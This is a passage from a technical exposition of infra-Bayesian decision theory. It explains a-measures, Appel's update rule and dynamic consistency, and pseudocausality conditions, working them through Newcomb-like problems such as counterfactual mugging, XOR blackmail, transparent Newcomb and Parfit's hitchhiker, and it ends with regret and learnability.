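To store them, Appel uses a pair (m, b) called an *a-measure*. The first part, m, gives each possible history a weight of at least 0, and the weights need not sum to 1. The second part, b, is a constant amount of utility, also at least 0. If U(x) is the utility of history x, the value of the a-measure is

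Σ m(x) U(x) + b, over all histories x.

An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure whose weights sum to 1 and whose constant is 0. Appel interprets the total weight as how much the agent cares about an environment, or how probable it is that the environment exists, and the constant as the utility the agent is guaranteed if the environment doesn't exist.

Suppose the agent has observed a history h. In simplified form, the rule changes each a-measure (m, b) as follows:

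m′ = m on the histories that begin with h, with the weights unchanged

b′ = b + Σ m(x) U(x), over the histories x that do not begin with h

The agent discards the details of what could have happened elsewhere and keeps only what those outcomes contribute to expected utility. *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)* calls this step the "raw update" because a rescaling follows it.

The calculation for counterfactual mugging combines Appel's rule with Gelb's payoffs, though it is not taken from either. If the policy is to pay, m puts 0.5 on "heads, and the agent loses $100" and 0.5 on "tails, and the agent gains $10,000". After heads, the first history keeps its weight and contributes 0.5 × 0 = 0, while the second goes into the constant and contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Paying is therefore worth 0.5. If the policy is to refuse, no money changes hands whichever way the coin lands. The heads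 branch contributes 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00495 and the constant is also 0.00495, so refusing is worth 0.0099. Both values are the same as before the toss, and the agent pays because paying is worth more.

The same calculation works for two other problems in which an observation would change an ordinary agent's mind. In XOR blackmail, the observation is the arrival of the letter. Gelb's losses become utilities of 1 for losing nothing, 0.999 for losing $1,000 and 0 for losing $1 million. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, the observation is that the man has reached town alive. Appel worked through this case with a driver whose predictions are right 99% of the time. Dying in the desert has utility 0, arriving and paying 0.4, and arriving without paying 0.5. The last column of the table gives the result of conditioning each policy's own distribution on the observation.

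| Problem and observation | Policy | Observed history | Constant | Value after the raw update | Ordinary conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | Pay | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | Refuse | 0.00495 | 0.00495 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| XOR blackmail, letter | Pay | 0.98901 | 0 | 0.98901 | 0.999 |
| | Refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | Pay | 0.396 | 0 | 0.396 | 0.4 |
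| | Refuse | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Ordinary conditioning favours the worse policy in all three problems. The hitchhiker's constant is 0 under either policy, because he dies if he doesn't reach town, and death has utility 0. He pays because of the weights, which are the probabilities of reaching town: 0.99 for a man who would pay and 0.01 for a man who wouldn't. The raw update doesn't scale these up to 1. In the other two problems, an agent without the constants would refuse to pay Omega and would pay the blackmailer. In XOR blackmail, an agent that refuses such letters has a 99% chance of a sound house and no letter, and it still counts that 0.99 when a letter arrives.

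### When the other branch makes no difference

Bayesian conditioning works well enough in most situations, and the new rule agrees with it there. Suppose the agent considers a single ordinary environment, in which the tails branch has expected utility t whatever the agent would do on heads. After heads, the raw update gives paying a value of 0.5t and refusing a value of 0.00495 + 0.5t. Both values include 0.5t, so that term cannot affect the choice. Subtracting it and dividing by the probability of heads, 0.5, gives 0 and 0.0099, the same values as ordinary conditioning. In counterfactual mugging the term doesn't cancel, because what the agent would do on heads affects what it gets on tails.

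An agent that assumes the worst over a set of distributions needs the constant even when there is no predictor. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and somebody draws one ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins a prize. Otherwise, the agent learns that it isn't yellow and must name red or black, winning the prize if it names the right colour.

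Before the draw, a plan to name black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. A plan to name red wins if the ball is red or yellow, and if there are no yellow balls the probability is only 1/3. So the agent plans to name black.

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions each distribution separately, the worst case for naming black is an urn with no black balls, where the chance of winning is 0. The worst case for naming red is an urn with 60 black balls, where the chance is 1/3. So the agent switches to red, even though no predictor is involved. With the constant, the agent keeps to its plan and names black. Let y be the probability of yellow. Naming black is worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3 for every y, and naming red is worth 1/3 + y, which is 1/3 at worst. Murphy can make black balls scarce only by making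 yellow ones common, and that raises the constant, which is the expected prize from yellow balls.

### Rescaling and the weight of a hypothesis

After the raw update, Appel shifts and rescales the values so that the worst possible result after h is 0 and the best possible is 1. Let c be the worst-case value if everything after h had utility 0, where the worst case also covers what the agent does after h. Let d be the highest worst-case value the agent could secure by its choice after h if everything after h had utility 1. The scale factor is P = d − c, and the rescaled value of an option is (raw value − c)/P.

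For counterfactual mugging, c is 0.00495, the refuser's utility from tails, and d is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, from a payer who also wins on tails. So P is about 0.995, and the rescaled values are about 0.4975 for paying and 0.0050 for refusing. In the ordinary environment with a fixed t, P is 0.5, the probability of heads.

P is better understood as the amount of utility at stake after h than as a probability. Appel calls it a probability in the definitions but warns that its values don't add up as probabilities should. In counterfactual mugging, P is 0.995 for heads even though the coin is fair. Nearly all the utility is at stake after heads, because the agent's choice there determines what happens after both heads and tails.

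A Bayesian agent with several hypotheses multiplies the weight of each by the probability it gave to the observation. Under Theorem 4 of Appel's 2020 post on belief functions, an infra-Bayesian agent multiplies by P instead. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under one, it faces Omega. Under the other, somebody asks for $100 on heads and nothing happens on tails. Heads has a probability of 0.5 under both, so a Bayesian who saw heads would learn nothing about which is true. The infra-Bayesian agent multiplies the Omega hypothesis's weight by 0.995 and the other's by 0.5, so the weight of the Omega hypothesis rises to about two thirds.

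The extra weight in that two thirds reflects only how much more the agent's choice matters if Omega is there. The agent has no new evidence about Omega, so the two thirds is not a degree of belief that Omega exists. The shift also doesn't make the agent more willing to pay than it was before the toss. If q is the original weight of the Omega hypothesis, a policy of paying gains $4,950 × q and loses $50 × (1 − q) on average, so it is worthwhile if q is above 1%. An agent using the update rule has the same threshold after heads.

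A hypothesis with P = 0 drops out of the mixture. An example is the hypothesis that anything may happen, including the meteor strike of the earlier betting game. Under this hypothesis, Murphy can always choose a disaster instead of h, so nothing the agent does after h can improve the worst case. The agent's choices then depend only on the hypotheses under which they matter. If P is 0 for every hypothesis, the agent cannot rescale and the update is undefined.

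### Why the later ranking agrees with the earlier one

Theorem 5 of the same post is the general result on dynamic consistency. Let π₋ₕ be the part of a policy that covers everything off-history, and let σ and τ be two ways of continuing after h. Write π₋ₕ•σ for the complete policy that combines π₋ₕ with σ. Let V be the worst-case expected utility before the update, and Vₕ the same quantity after it. Then, whenever the update is defined,

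if Vₕ(σ) > Vₕ(τ), then V(π₋ₕ•σ) > V(π₋ₕ•τ),

and the same holds with "=" or "<" in both places. If the agent prefers one continuation after seeing h, it would also have preferred it in advance, provided that the rest of its policy stays the same. It never has a reason to tie its own hands.

The theorem rests on an identity, Proposition 10, whose proof is in *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*. In the notation used here it is

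V(π₋ₕ•σ) = c + P × Vₕ(σ).

The main step of the proof splits the expected utility of any a-measure into three parts: the contribution from histories that begin with h, the contribution from histories that don't, and the constant. The raw update moves the second part into the constant, which leaves the total unchanged. Every a-measure that Murphy could choose therefore has the same value before and after the update, so the lowest value is also unchanged. Rescaling then subtracts c and divides by P. Neither number depends on how the agent continues after h, and P is positive, so the order of the continuations stays the same. For paying in counterfactual mugging, the identity gives 0.00495 + 0.995 × 0.4975 ≈ 0.5, as it should.

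Updating would make an a-measure's constant infinite if a wrong prediction could send the agent to Nirvana, where reward is infinite, on a history other than the one observed. Appel therefore removes such a-measures before updating. This cannot change the minimum, because Murphy would never have chosen them.

Proposition 11 in the same collection of proofs shows that updating on one history and then on what follows it gives the same result as a single update on the whole sequence. The agent can therefore update after each observation without going back to its original hypothesis.

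A drawback of this consistency is that an agent's beliefs after an observation depend on what it wants, which they don't in Bayesian theory. The constant in an a-measure is an amount of utility, so two agents with the same hypothesis and the same evidence but different goals will generally have different a-measures after updating. Setting the off-history utility to zero would remove this dependence, and Appel notes that this choice gives the closest analogy with ordinary probability theory. But the agent would then not care what happens off-history, including in the tails branch, so it wouldn't pay on heads.

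Kosoy and Appel show that an agent can follow the plan without a commitment device while still updating. Their theorem doesn't settle the dispute over whether the agent should pay. They designed the rule to preserve the earlier ranking, so its success in doing so isn't independent evidence that the earlier ranking was the right one to keep.

A learning agent has a more practical reason to keep to its plan. The usual performance guarantees for learning compare what the agent gets with what it could have got, as judged from its starting hypotheses, and an agent that later abandons its plan may lose the guarantee. But an earlier self sometimes has reason to trust a later one. If an agent starts with a guess about a hard piece of mathematics and then works out the answer, its earlier self would want it to use the answer. This holds even where the answer overturns the original ranking, so dynamic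 consistency with the first guess is the wrong standard in such cases.

### Where the plan comes from

Theorem 5 compares continuations with the rest of the policy fixed, so it would apply equally to an agent with a poor plan. Theorem 6, which Appel calls "Maximin UDT", concerns which plan the agent chooses at the start. An agent following UDT, in the form used here, chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, judged before any observation.

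Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments. For an environment e in S and a policy π, let E(U; π, e) be the expected utility of following π in e, including the effects of any predictions that e makes about π. Appel turns S into a belief function Θ by listing, for each policy, the distributions over histories that the environments in S would produce. The theorem is that the two have the same best policies:

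argmax over π of [inf over e in S of E(U; π, e)] = argmax over π of V_Θ(π).

"argmax" means the policies with the highest value, "inf" means the lowest value over the set (or the limit that the values approach), and V_Θ(π) is the worst-case expected utility of π under Θ. If S contains only one environment, Murphy has no choice to make, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in that environment, as UDT does. In counterfactual mugging, that policy is to pay.

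The list of distributions for each policy doesn't yet meet the formal requirements for a hypothesis. To meet them, Appel adds mixtures and limits of the listed distributions, along with further a-measures that are at least as good for the agent. None of these additions lowers the worst case. Appel then shifts and rescales all the values, using the same two numbers for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

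The equation is close to a restatement, because Appel builds Θ from the same outcomes that UDT would compare. Most of the difficulty is in showing that Θ satisfies the requirements, so that the other theorems, including Theorem 5, apply to it. The theorem shows that belief functions can express UDT's problems without distorting them. It covers transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, but only as a belief function, because converting that belief function back into a set of ordinary environments is a separate step that can fail.

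### What the theorems assume

The definitions require deterministic policies, so any coin must again come from the environment. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death waits in whichever city it predicts the agent will visit. Appel's claim covers a version in which the agent can pay for a random coin and so escape some of the time.

The agent must also remember its whole history, because a policy assigns an action to each sequence of past observations. This requirement excludes the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver reaches two identical junctions and cannot tell which one he is at. As of 2020, Appel had not fitted that problem into the theory.

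A further condition is that changing what the policy prescribes at very late times must have only a small effect on what happens now. More exactly, for any tolerance ε, there must be a time n such that any two policies that agree up to n produce present behaviour that differs by at most ε. In Theorem 6, the same n must work for every environment in S, which is automatic if S is finite. A problem with a fixed horizon, such as a single play of counterfactual mugging, always satisfies the condition because there is nothing after the last step to change.

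When a problem repeats forever, Omega may examine the agent's entire policy, but the influence of distant rounds must fade. Appel's example is repeated Newcomb. The condition allows an Omega that fills Box B if it predicts that the agent will one-box on each of the next 100 rounds, since a change of policy in round 1,000,000 then affects nothing before about round 999,900. It rules out an Omega that fills the box only for agents that will one-box forever, since a plan to take both boxes once, in round 1,000,000, would leave Box B empty in round 1.

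Without such a condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose Omega gives an agent a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first takes both boxes in round t, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more round is always better and waiting forever is worst, so every policy is worse than some other. But the condition also excludes problems with an obvious answer, such as one where Omega rewards only permanent one-boxers and the best policy is plainly to one-box forever. Appel needs the condition to prove in general that an optimal policy exists, and that an agent's beliefs about finite stretches of time fit together with its beliefs about the whole future.

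Appel called applying the theory to these puzzles "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. In counterfactual mugging, the agent knows the prize, the coin and Omega's rule before the toss. Appel was much more interested in whether an agent with a broad range of hypotheses could learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

The other caveat is that calculating the constant requires the off-history policy, π₋ₕ, so the agent must know what it would have done in every situation that didn't arise. Appel presents this as part of a theoretical ideal and says real agents don't meet it.

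In a variation on counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards gives the agent $10,000 if it had predicted that the agent would pay on both sides. A policy of paying on both sides gains $9,900. Refusing on both sides gains nothing, and paying on only one side loses $50 on average. After heads, then, the agent should pay exactly when it would have paid on tails. If it is wrong about what it would have done on tails, it will choose wrongly on heads.

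Even an agent that knows itself perfectly can get stuck refusing to pay. If its policy is to refuse on both sides, it correctly calculates after either heads or tails that paying would only lose it money. Both calculations agree with its ranking before the toss, as Theorem 5 requires, because each holds the other half of the policy fixed. The agent gets the $9,900 only if it chooses both halves together before the toss.

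## Pseudocausality: whether a wrong prediction can be exposed

The encoding penalizes Murphy for a wrong prediction only if the agent acts against it. A mispredicted agent always does so in Newcomb's problem, and does so half the time in counterfactual mugging. The encoding fails in full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, because a wrong prediction can keep the agent out of the only situation in which it could act against that prediction.

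### The full box that never appears

Suppose the agent would take only Box B on seeing it full, which is Omega's condition for filling it, but Murphy picks an environment with a built-in prediction that the agent would take both boxes. Box B is then empty, so the agent does whatever its policy prescribes for an empty box and leaves with at most $1,000. It never sees the full box, where taking only Box B would have proved the prediction wrong.

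Gelb calculates the worst cases using a loss of 0 for $1 million, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. In the table, "contradiction" marks a branch whose probability is removed, so it counts as a loss of 0. The predictions π(1,1) and π(2,1) share a column because Omega fills the box under both. The last column gives the loss against a real Omega, which predicts correctly.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts π(1,1) or π(2,1): box full | Murphy predicts π(1,2): box empty | Murphy predicts π(2,2): box empty | Worst case | Real loss |
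| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π(1,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 0 |
| π(1,2) | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |
| π(2,1) | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| π(2,2) | 0 (contradiction) | 0 (contradiction) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Only π(1,1) and π(2,1) actually earn the million. In the worst-case column, π(1,1) is joint last, and π(2,1) ties with π(2,2), the policy of always taking both boxes. So the agent will take both boxes if it sees Box B empty, but it has no reason to prefer either action if it sees the box full. If it settles on π(2,1), Omega fills the box and the agent gets a million dollars it didn't expect. If it settles on π(2,2), it gets $1,000.

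A larger penalty doesn't help. Appel's 2020 post presents the same problem with smaller sums and an infinite reward for Nirvana, and the same two policies still tie because the agent has no chance of getting that reward.

Whatever the agent's policy, Murphy can leave the box empty without being shown wrong. If the agent would one-box on seeing it empty, Murphy predicts π(1,2), and if it would two-box, Murphy predicts π(2,2). Either way, the box is empty and the prediction matches what the agent then does. The agent can get at most $1,000, by taking both boxes.

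### Appel's condition on belief functions

Appel's 2020 post has a condition that separates hypotheses with this defect from hypotheses without it. Let C(π) be the set of complete histories in which every action is the one π prescribes, whatever the observations. Let supp(m), the support of a distribution m, be the set of histories to which m gives positive probability. A belief function Θ without Nirvana is *pseudocausal* if, for every pair of policies π and π′,

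if m ∈ Θ(π) and supp(m) ⊆ C(π′), then m ∈ Θ(π′).

In words, suppose that a distribution is possible under one policy, and that an agent with another policy could have produced every history in its support. The two policies then differ only in situations that have zero probability under that distribution, so the distribution must be possible under the other policy too. (Appel's full version also covers weighted distributions and policies that leave some situations undecided.)

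Ordinary environments behave this way automatically. If a policy π produces the distribution m in an environment, then so does any policy π′ that acts as π does in every situation with nonzero probability under m. The environment receives the same actions from both policies, and its response doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in other situations.

The belief function for the perfect full-box-dependent problem violates the condition. Since Omega is always right, each policy has a single possible outcome:

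Θ(π(1,1)) = Θ(π(2,1)) = {box full, agent takes one, $1,000,000}

Θ(π(1,2)) = {box empty, agent takes one, $0}

Θ(π(2,2)) = {box empty, agent takes both, $1,000}

An agent with policy π(2,1) would also take both boxes if it saw Box B empty. The outcome listed for π(2,2) is therefore compatible with π(2,1), but it is missing from Θ(π(2,1)). Similarly, the outcome for π(1,2) is compatible with π(1,1) but missing from Θ(π(1,1)). Adding the two missing outcomes would satisfy the condition, but would also raise the worst-case loss of π(2,1) to 0.999 and that of π(1,1) to 1, which are the figures in Gelb's table. Converting the problem into a set of environments in effect adds those outcomes.

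### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Appel distinguishes three classes of hypothesis. All of them must meet some general requirements, such as the limit described earlier on the influence of very late policy changes.

| Class | Nirvana | Extra condition | Where such a hypothesis comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Allowed | Every distribution belongs to an environment that fits the hypothesis under all policies | Running each policy in a set of environments |
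| Pseudocausal | None | The condition above | Running each policy in a set of environments and keeping only the results without Nirvana |
| Acausal | None | None | Any list of possible distributions for each policy that meets the general requirements |

Every pseudocausal hypothesis is therefore also acausal, and perfect full-box-dependent Newcomb is acausal without being pseudocausal.

By Appel's translation theorem, adding Nirvana in a particular way turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and removing it returns the original. Removing Nirvana from any causal hypothesis leaves a pseudocausal one. By a further result, every causal hypothesis corresponds to a set of environments. Together, these results mean that the pseudocausal hypotheses are exactly those that a set of environments can represent when Murphy avoids Nirvana.

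Because of the theorem, the choice between the two forms is partly a matter of taste. One can drop Nirvana and reason with belief functions directly, or keep it so that every hypothesis is a set of environments. The form without Nirvana is more convenient for building a prior from several causal hypotheses, however. Mixing the causal versions directly breaks one of the general requirements, so Appel has to remove Nirvana from each hypothesis, mix the results, and then add Nirvana again.

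*The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* (Appel, 2021) describes the classes more simply, by what the hidden state of the world has to contain. For a causal hypothesis, the state can be a deterministic environment, which specifies an observation for every sequence of actions. For a pseudocausal hypothesis, it can be a single complete history, which Appel calls a destiny. The agent sees the destined observations as long as its actions match the destiny, and gets the maximum utility the first time they don't. Murphy therefore picks the worst destiny that the agent will fulfil, and the agent protects itself by choosing a policy that contradicts bad destinies. An acausal hypothesis may need a state that contains the agent's policy as well as the destiny, so that Omega can react to the policy itself.

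Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail are both pseudocausal, and in both the agent's action is correlated with what has already happened or with what happens in another branch. The agent can exploit those correlations by making bad outcomes inconsistent, but only through actions it has some chance of taking. Appel corrected a reader whose summary of the 2021 post described pseudocausal hypotheses as excluding influence from the policy.

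### Gelb's condition on problems

Gelb uses the same word for a property of Newcombian problems, which come with a loss function. Let ν^π be the distribution over complete histories for an agent with policy π when Omega predicts it correctly. A problem ν is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

if supp(ν^π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal.

Pseudocausality requires every policy worse than π* to differ from π* in at least one situation that has positive probability under the worse policy. Otherwise, Murphy could treat an agent with policy π* as though it had the worse policy, and the agent would never reach a situation where its behaviour could show the difference.

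The full-box-dependent problem has two candidates for π*, and both fail. If π* is π(1,1), then π(1,2) leads to "box empty, agent takes one". That outcome is compatible with π(1,1), but π(1,2) has a loss of 1. If π* is π(2,1), then π(2,2) leads to "box empty, agent takes both". That outcome is compatible with π(2,1), but π(2,2) has a loss of 0.999.

Gelb introduces the condition to prove a theorem about repeated play: when the condition holds, the best worst-case loss in the encoding approaches the optimal loss in the real problem. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, then for every optimal policy there is a worse policy that Murphy can predict without risk of contradiction, so every optimal policy has a worst-case loss above the true optimum. Every other policy does too, since Murphy can predict it correctly. Repetition doesn't change this, because Murphy can make the same wrong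 prediction in every episode.

Appel's condition applies to a hypothesis, which has no losses attached, and must hold for every pair of policies. Gelb's condition applies to a problem together with its losses, and needs to hold for only one optimal policy. A problem can therefore satisfy Gelb's condition even though its belief function violates Appel's, as happens in the other version of transparent Newcomb.

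### The empty-box-dependent version

Here Omega's move depends on what the agent would do if it saw Box B empty. The best policy is π(1,2), which earns $1,001,000. Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to this payoff, about 0.001 to $1 million, and 1 to $1,000.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts π(1,1): box full | Murphy predicts π(1,2): box full | Murphy predicts π(2,1) or π(2,2): box empty | Worst case | Real loss |
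| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π(1,1) | 0.001 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 (contradiction) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| π(1,2) | 0 (contradiction) | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 | 0 |
| π(2,1) | 0.001 | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π(2,2) | 0 (contradiction) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every worst case equals the real loss, so the agent chooses π(1,2). It can rule out an empty box because Omega leaves Box B empty only for agents that would then take both boxes. If Murphy left the box empty, an agent with policy π(1,2) would take Box B alone, get nothing, and prove the prediction wrong. The agent's plan to leave the $1,000 behind protects it from finding Box B empty, so it never has to carry the plan out.

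The problem meets Gelb's condition, because π(1,2) is the only optimal policy and no other policy leads to an outcome compatible with it. Its belief function doesn't meet Appel's condition, however. The policy π(1,1) leads to "box full, agent takes one", which is compatible with π(2,1), but π(2,1) itself can only lead to "box empty, agent takes both". Murphy could therefore mistake an agent with policy π(2,1) for one with π(1,1) and fill the box. The agent would then never see the empty box that would expose the mistake.

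That misprediction would benefit the agent, so Murphy doesn't make it, and adding the missing outcome leaves the worst case unchanged. This depends on the agent's losses. If the agent wanted to leave with as little money as possible, a wrongly filled box would hurt it in a way it could not expose, and the same Omega would present it with a problem that fails Gelb's condition. So a misprediction that nobody can expose matters for getting the right decision only if it hurts the agent.

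### Mispredictions that seldom come to light

Both conditions depend only on whether the chance of exposing a wrong prediction is zero, which is the right test if Nirvana has infinite reward. In the 2021 post, Appel favoured a Nirvana worth 1, the maximum ordinary utility. An infinite reward can lead an agent to adopt a policy merely because some hypothesis never treats that policy as certain, regardless of the policy's ordinary results. With a finite reward, the size of the chance of exposure also matters.

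The 2021 version of the condition is an inequality. For hypotheses made of ordinary probability distributions, it can be written as follows, for all policies π and π′ and every utility function U with values between 0 and 1:

min over m ∈ Θ(π) of [ Σ m(x) U(x), over x in C(π′), + m(all histories outside C(π′)) ] ≥ V_Θ(π′).

The condition is that being mispredicted is never worse than being predicted correctly. On the left side, the world treats the agent as having policy π when it actually has π′, and the agent gets utility 1 wherever its actions show the difference. On the right side, the world predicts the agent correctly.

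Few problems pass this for every utility function. In counterfactual mugging, take a utility function that gives 1 to both outcomes of a correctly predicted payer and 0 to getting nothing on tails. A payer mistaken for a refuser then gets 1 on heads, by contradicting the prediction, and 0 on tails. That averages 0.5, against 1 for correct prediction. Appel therefore also defines a graded condition, *x-pseudocausality*, in which the utilities on the right-hand side are capped at a number x between 0 and 1. For hypotheses made of ordinary distributions, it is equivalent to

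m(all histories outside C(π′)) ≥ x × d(m, Θ(π′)), for every m in Θ(π),

where d is the total variation distance from m to the nearest distribution in Θ(π′), that is, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The more a misprediction changes what happens, the more likely the agent must be to expose it.

The largest x that works is 1 for Newcomb's problem, 0.5 for counterfactual mugging and 0.01 for XOR blackmail. No positive x works for transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. The value for XOR blackmail is low because a payer whom the blackmailer mistakes for a refuser gets a letter only 1% of the time. But this mistake benefits the payer, and the agent still makes the right decision with the actual payoffs.

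Parfit's hitchhiker has a similarly low figure, and there the misprediction kills the hitchhiker. We again use Appel's 99% accurate driver, with utilities of 0 for death, 0.4 for arriving and paying, 0.5 for arriving without paying, and N for Nirvana.

| Hitchhiker's policy | Murphy predicts "pay" | Murphy predicts "refuse" | Worst case, N = 100 | Worst case, N = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
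| Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With N = 100, the man pays and values his policy correctly. With N = 1, he still pays, but he expects a utility of only 0.01 from a policy that would actually bring him 0.396. His estimate is low because Murphy has him mistaken for a refuser and left in the desert, and he reaches town and disproves the prediction only one time in a hundred.

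Appel remarks that small changes to such a problem can produce a plainly wrong decision. One such change lets the man set off on foot for a guaranteed utility of 0.1. If Murphy predicts that he will wait for the driver, setting off contradicts the prediction at once, so walking is worth 0.1 in the worst case. With N = 1 he will walk, although waiting and paying would have been worth almost four times as much. The problem still satisfies Gelb's condition, because the chance of exposing a wrong prediction isn't zero. Gelb's theorem concerns many repetitions, over which small chances of exposure accumulate, and it doesn't guarantee the right decision in a single play.

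If the driver never errs, the man has no chance of exposing a wrong prediction. Murphy can then leave him to die whether or not he would have paid, so both policies are worth 0 for any value of N.

### Sorting the problems

For each problem, the table gives the probability that an agent following the best policy will expose the misprediction most likely to cause trouble. Predictors are perfect unless the table gives an error rate, and "pseudocausal" has Gelb's meaning.

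| Problem | Best policy | Murphy predicts instead | Chance of exposure | Pseudocausal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take both | 1 | Yes |
| Death in Damascus, with a coin for sale | Buy the coin | Go straight to one city | 1 | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on heads | Refuse | 0.5 | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | 0.99 | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, empty-box-dependent | π(1,2) | Take both if empty | 1 | Yes |
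| Transparent Newcomb, full-box-dependent | π(1,1) or π(2,1) | Take both if full | 0 | No |
| The same, with error rate ε | π(2,1) | Take both if full | ε | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | Refuse | 0 | No |
| The same, with a 1% error rate | Pay | Refuse | 0.01 | Yes |

In Death in Damascus, an agent that picks a city itself always finds Death there. If it buys a coin whose toss Death cannot foresee and uses it to pick the city, it survives half the time. Suppose dying has a loss of 1 and surviving after paying for the coin has a loss of 0.01. Buying the coin then has an expected loss of 0.505, compared with 1 for going straight to either city. Death's foresight hurts the agent's prospects but doesn't make the problem hard to encode. The agent has to act straight away, so if Death predicted that it wouldn't buy the coin, buying it shows that the prediction was wrong.

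Appel's rule of thumb for perfect predictors is that the encoding works if the agent must make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, and fails if the agent must make a good situation worse to bring it about. In one version of transparent Newcomb, the bad situation is an empty Box B, and an agent that would make it worse by leaving the $1,000 behind never finds the box empty. If Murphy shows the agent an empty box anyway, the agent can disprove the prediction by leaving the $1,000. In the other version, the good situation is a full Box B, and only an agent that would give up the $1,000 by taking Box B alone finds it full. If Murphy never shows the agent a full box, the agent has no chance to disprove the prediction. The encoding fails for the hitchhiker for the same reason, since reaching town is a good situation and paying makes it slightly worse.

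The rule is only a rough guide. In counterfactual mugging, paying makes a bad situation worse but doesn't prevent it, because the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent would do. The problem is pseudocausal because Omega's wrong predictions cannot affect the coin. It is safer to check whether a harmful misprediction leaves the agent some chance of reaching the situation the prediction was about.

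### Whether the agent solves transparent Newcomb

Appel's 2020 post lists transparent Newcomb among the problems where the theory agrees with updateless decision theory, but it also shows the encoding failing with a perfect predictor. Both statements are correct because they concern agents whose hypotheses have different forms.

Suppose first that the agent's hypothesis is the acausal belief function itself, which assigns each policy the single outcome listed earlier. Murphy then has no choice to make. The losses are 0 for π(1,1) and π(2,1), 1 for π(1,2) and 0.999 for π(2,2), so the agent plans to take only Box B if it sees the box full. Theorem 6, Appel's result about Maximin UDT, covers this case.

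Appel's update rule also applies to acausal hypotheses, so the agent keeps to its plan after seeing the million. Suppose it would take both boxes if Box B were empty. After it sees a full box, taking only Box B has a value of 1. Taking both has a value of 0.001, because a full box has zero probability under that policy and the only value left is the utility of the $1,000 from the empty-box branch. The agent therefore takes only Box B.

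Now suppose the agent's hypothesis is a set of environments, one for each prediction. Murphy can choose an environment with an empty box, so the worst-case loss is at least 0.999. Omega is always right in the original problem, but translating the belief function into environments allows it to be wrong whenever nobody could prove the error.

A theorem in the 2021 post shows why a cleverer choice of hidden states would not avoid this. If Murphy chooses the transitions in a suitably well-behaved decision process with hidden states, and the agent affects the process only through its actions, the resulting belief function is pseudocausal, up to a rescaling. To represent an acausal problem in such a process, Appel must also make the starting state depend on the agent's policy. The policy is then an input to the world, as it was in the original policy-dependent environment ν.

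An agent can therefore solve perfect transparent Newcomb if someone gives it a hypothesis that specifies what follows from each of its policies. Appel nevertheless wants problems stated as environments, because that form is much more restrictive and so offers a better chance of finding a practical learning algorithm. Kosoy's claim to Filan that the theory handles "at least a very large class" of these problems needed that qualification, because the class excludes the perfect full-box-dependent problem for agents that learn with hypotheses of this form.

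## Learning to do well when the problem repeats

Kosoy proposes testing infra-Bayesianism with repeated play, in which the agent has to learn that Omega exists and how Omega behaves. A single play cannot be the test, because an agent that doesn't know how Omega behaves cannot find out before it chooses. Its choice therefore reflects only the prior its designer gave it. Over many plays, the agent can gather evidence, and one can compare its results with those of an agent that understood the game from the beginning.

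### Regret and learnability

In Appel's 2020 definitions, the agent receives a reward r_n between 0 and 1 at each step n, and the utility of a whole history is

U_γ = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^n r_n, over n = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The first hundred steps carry 63% of the total weight if γ is 0.99, but only 1% if γ is 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the utility lost during any fixed period of experiment approaches zero, and the total utility depends on how well the agent does afterwards.

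The *regret* of a policy π on a hypothesis Θ is the gap between the best worst case and the policy's own:

R(π, Θ) = [max over π* of V_Θ(π*)] − V_Θ(π),

where V_Θ(π) is again the worst-case expected utility of π. If Θ contains only one environment, this is the ordinary regret of Bayesian learning theory.

A collection of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret on every hypothesis in the collection tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The agent doesn't know in advance which hypothesis is true, so the same family has to work for all of them.

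Some collections are not learnable because they contain traps. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors at the first step. One door leads to a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to 0 forever. The good door is on the left under one hypothesis and on the right under another. Whichever door a policy picks, its regret is nearly 1 under one of the two hypotheses, however close γ is to 1. Appel describes learnability as a weak no-traps condition.

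According to Proposition 12 of Appel's 2020 post on belief functions, an infra-Bayesian agent will learn any learnable collection of hypotheses. The agent only has to give every hypothesis some positive prior weight and follow the policy with the best worst-case value for the whole prior.

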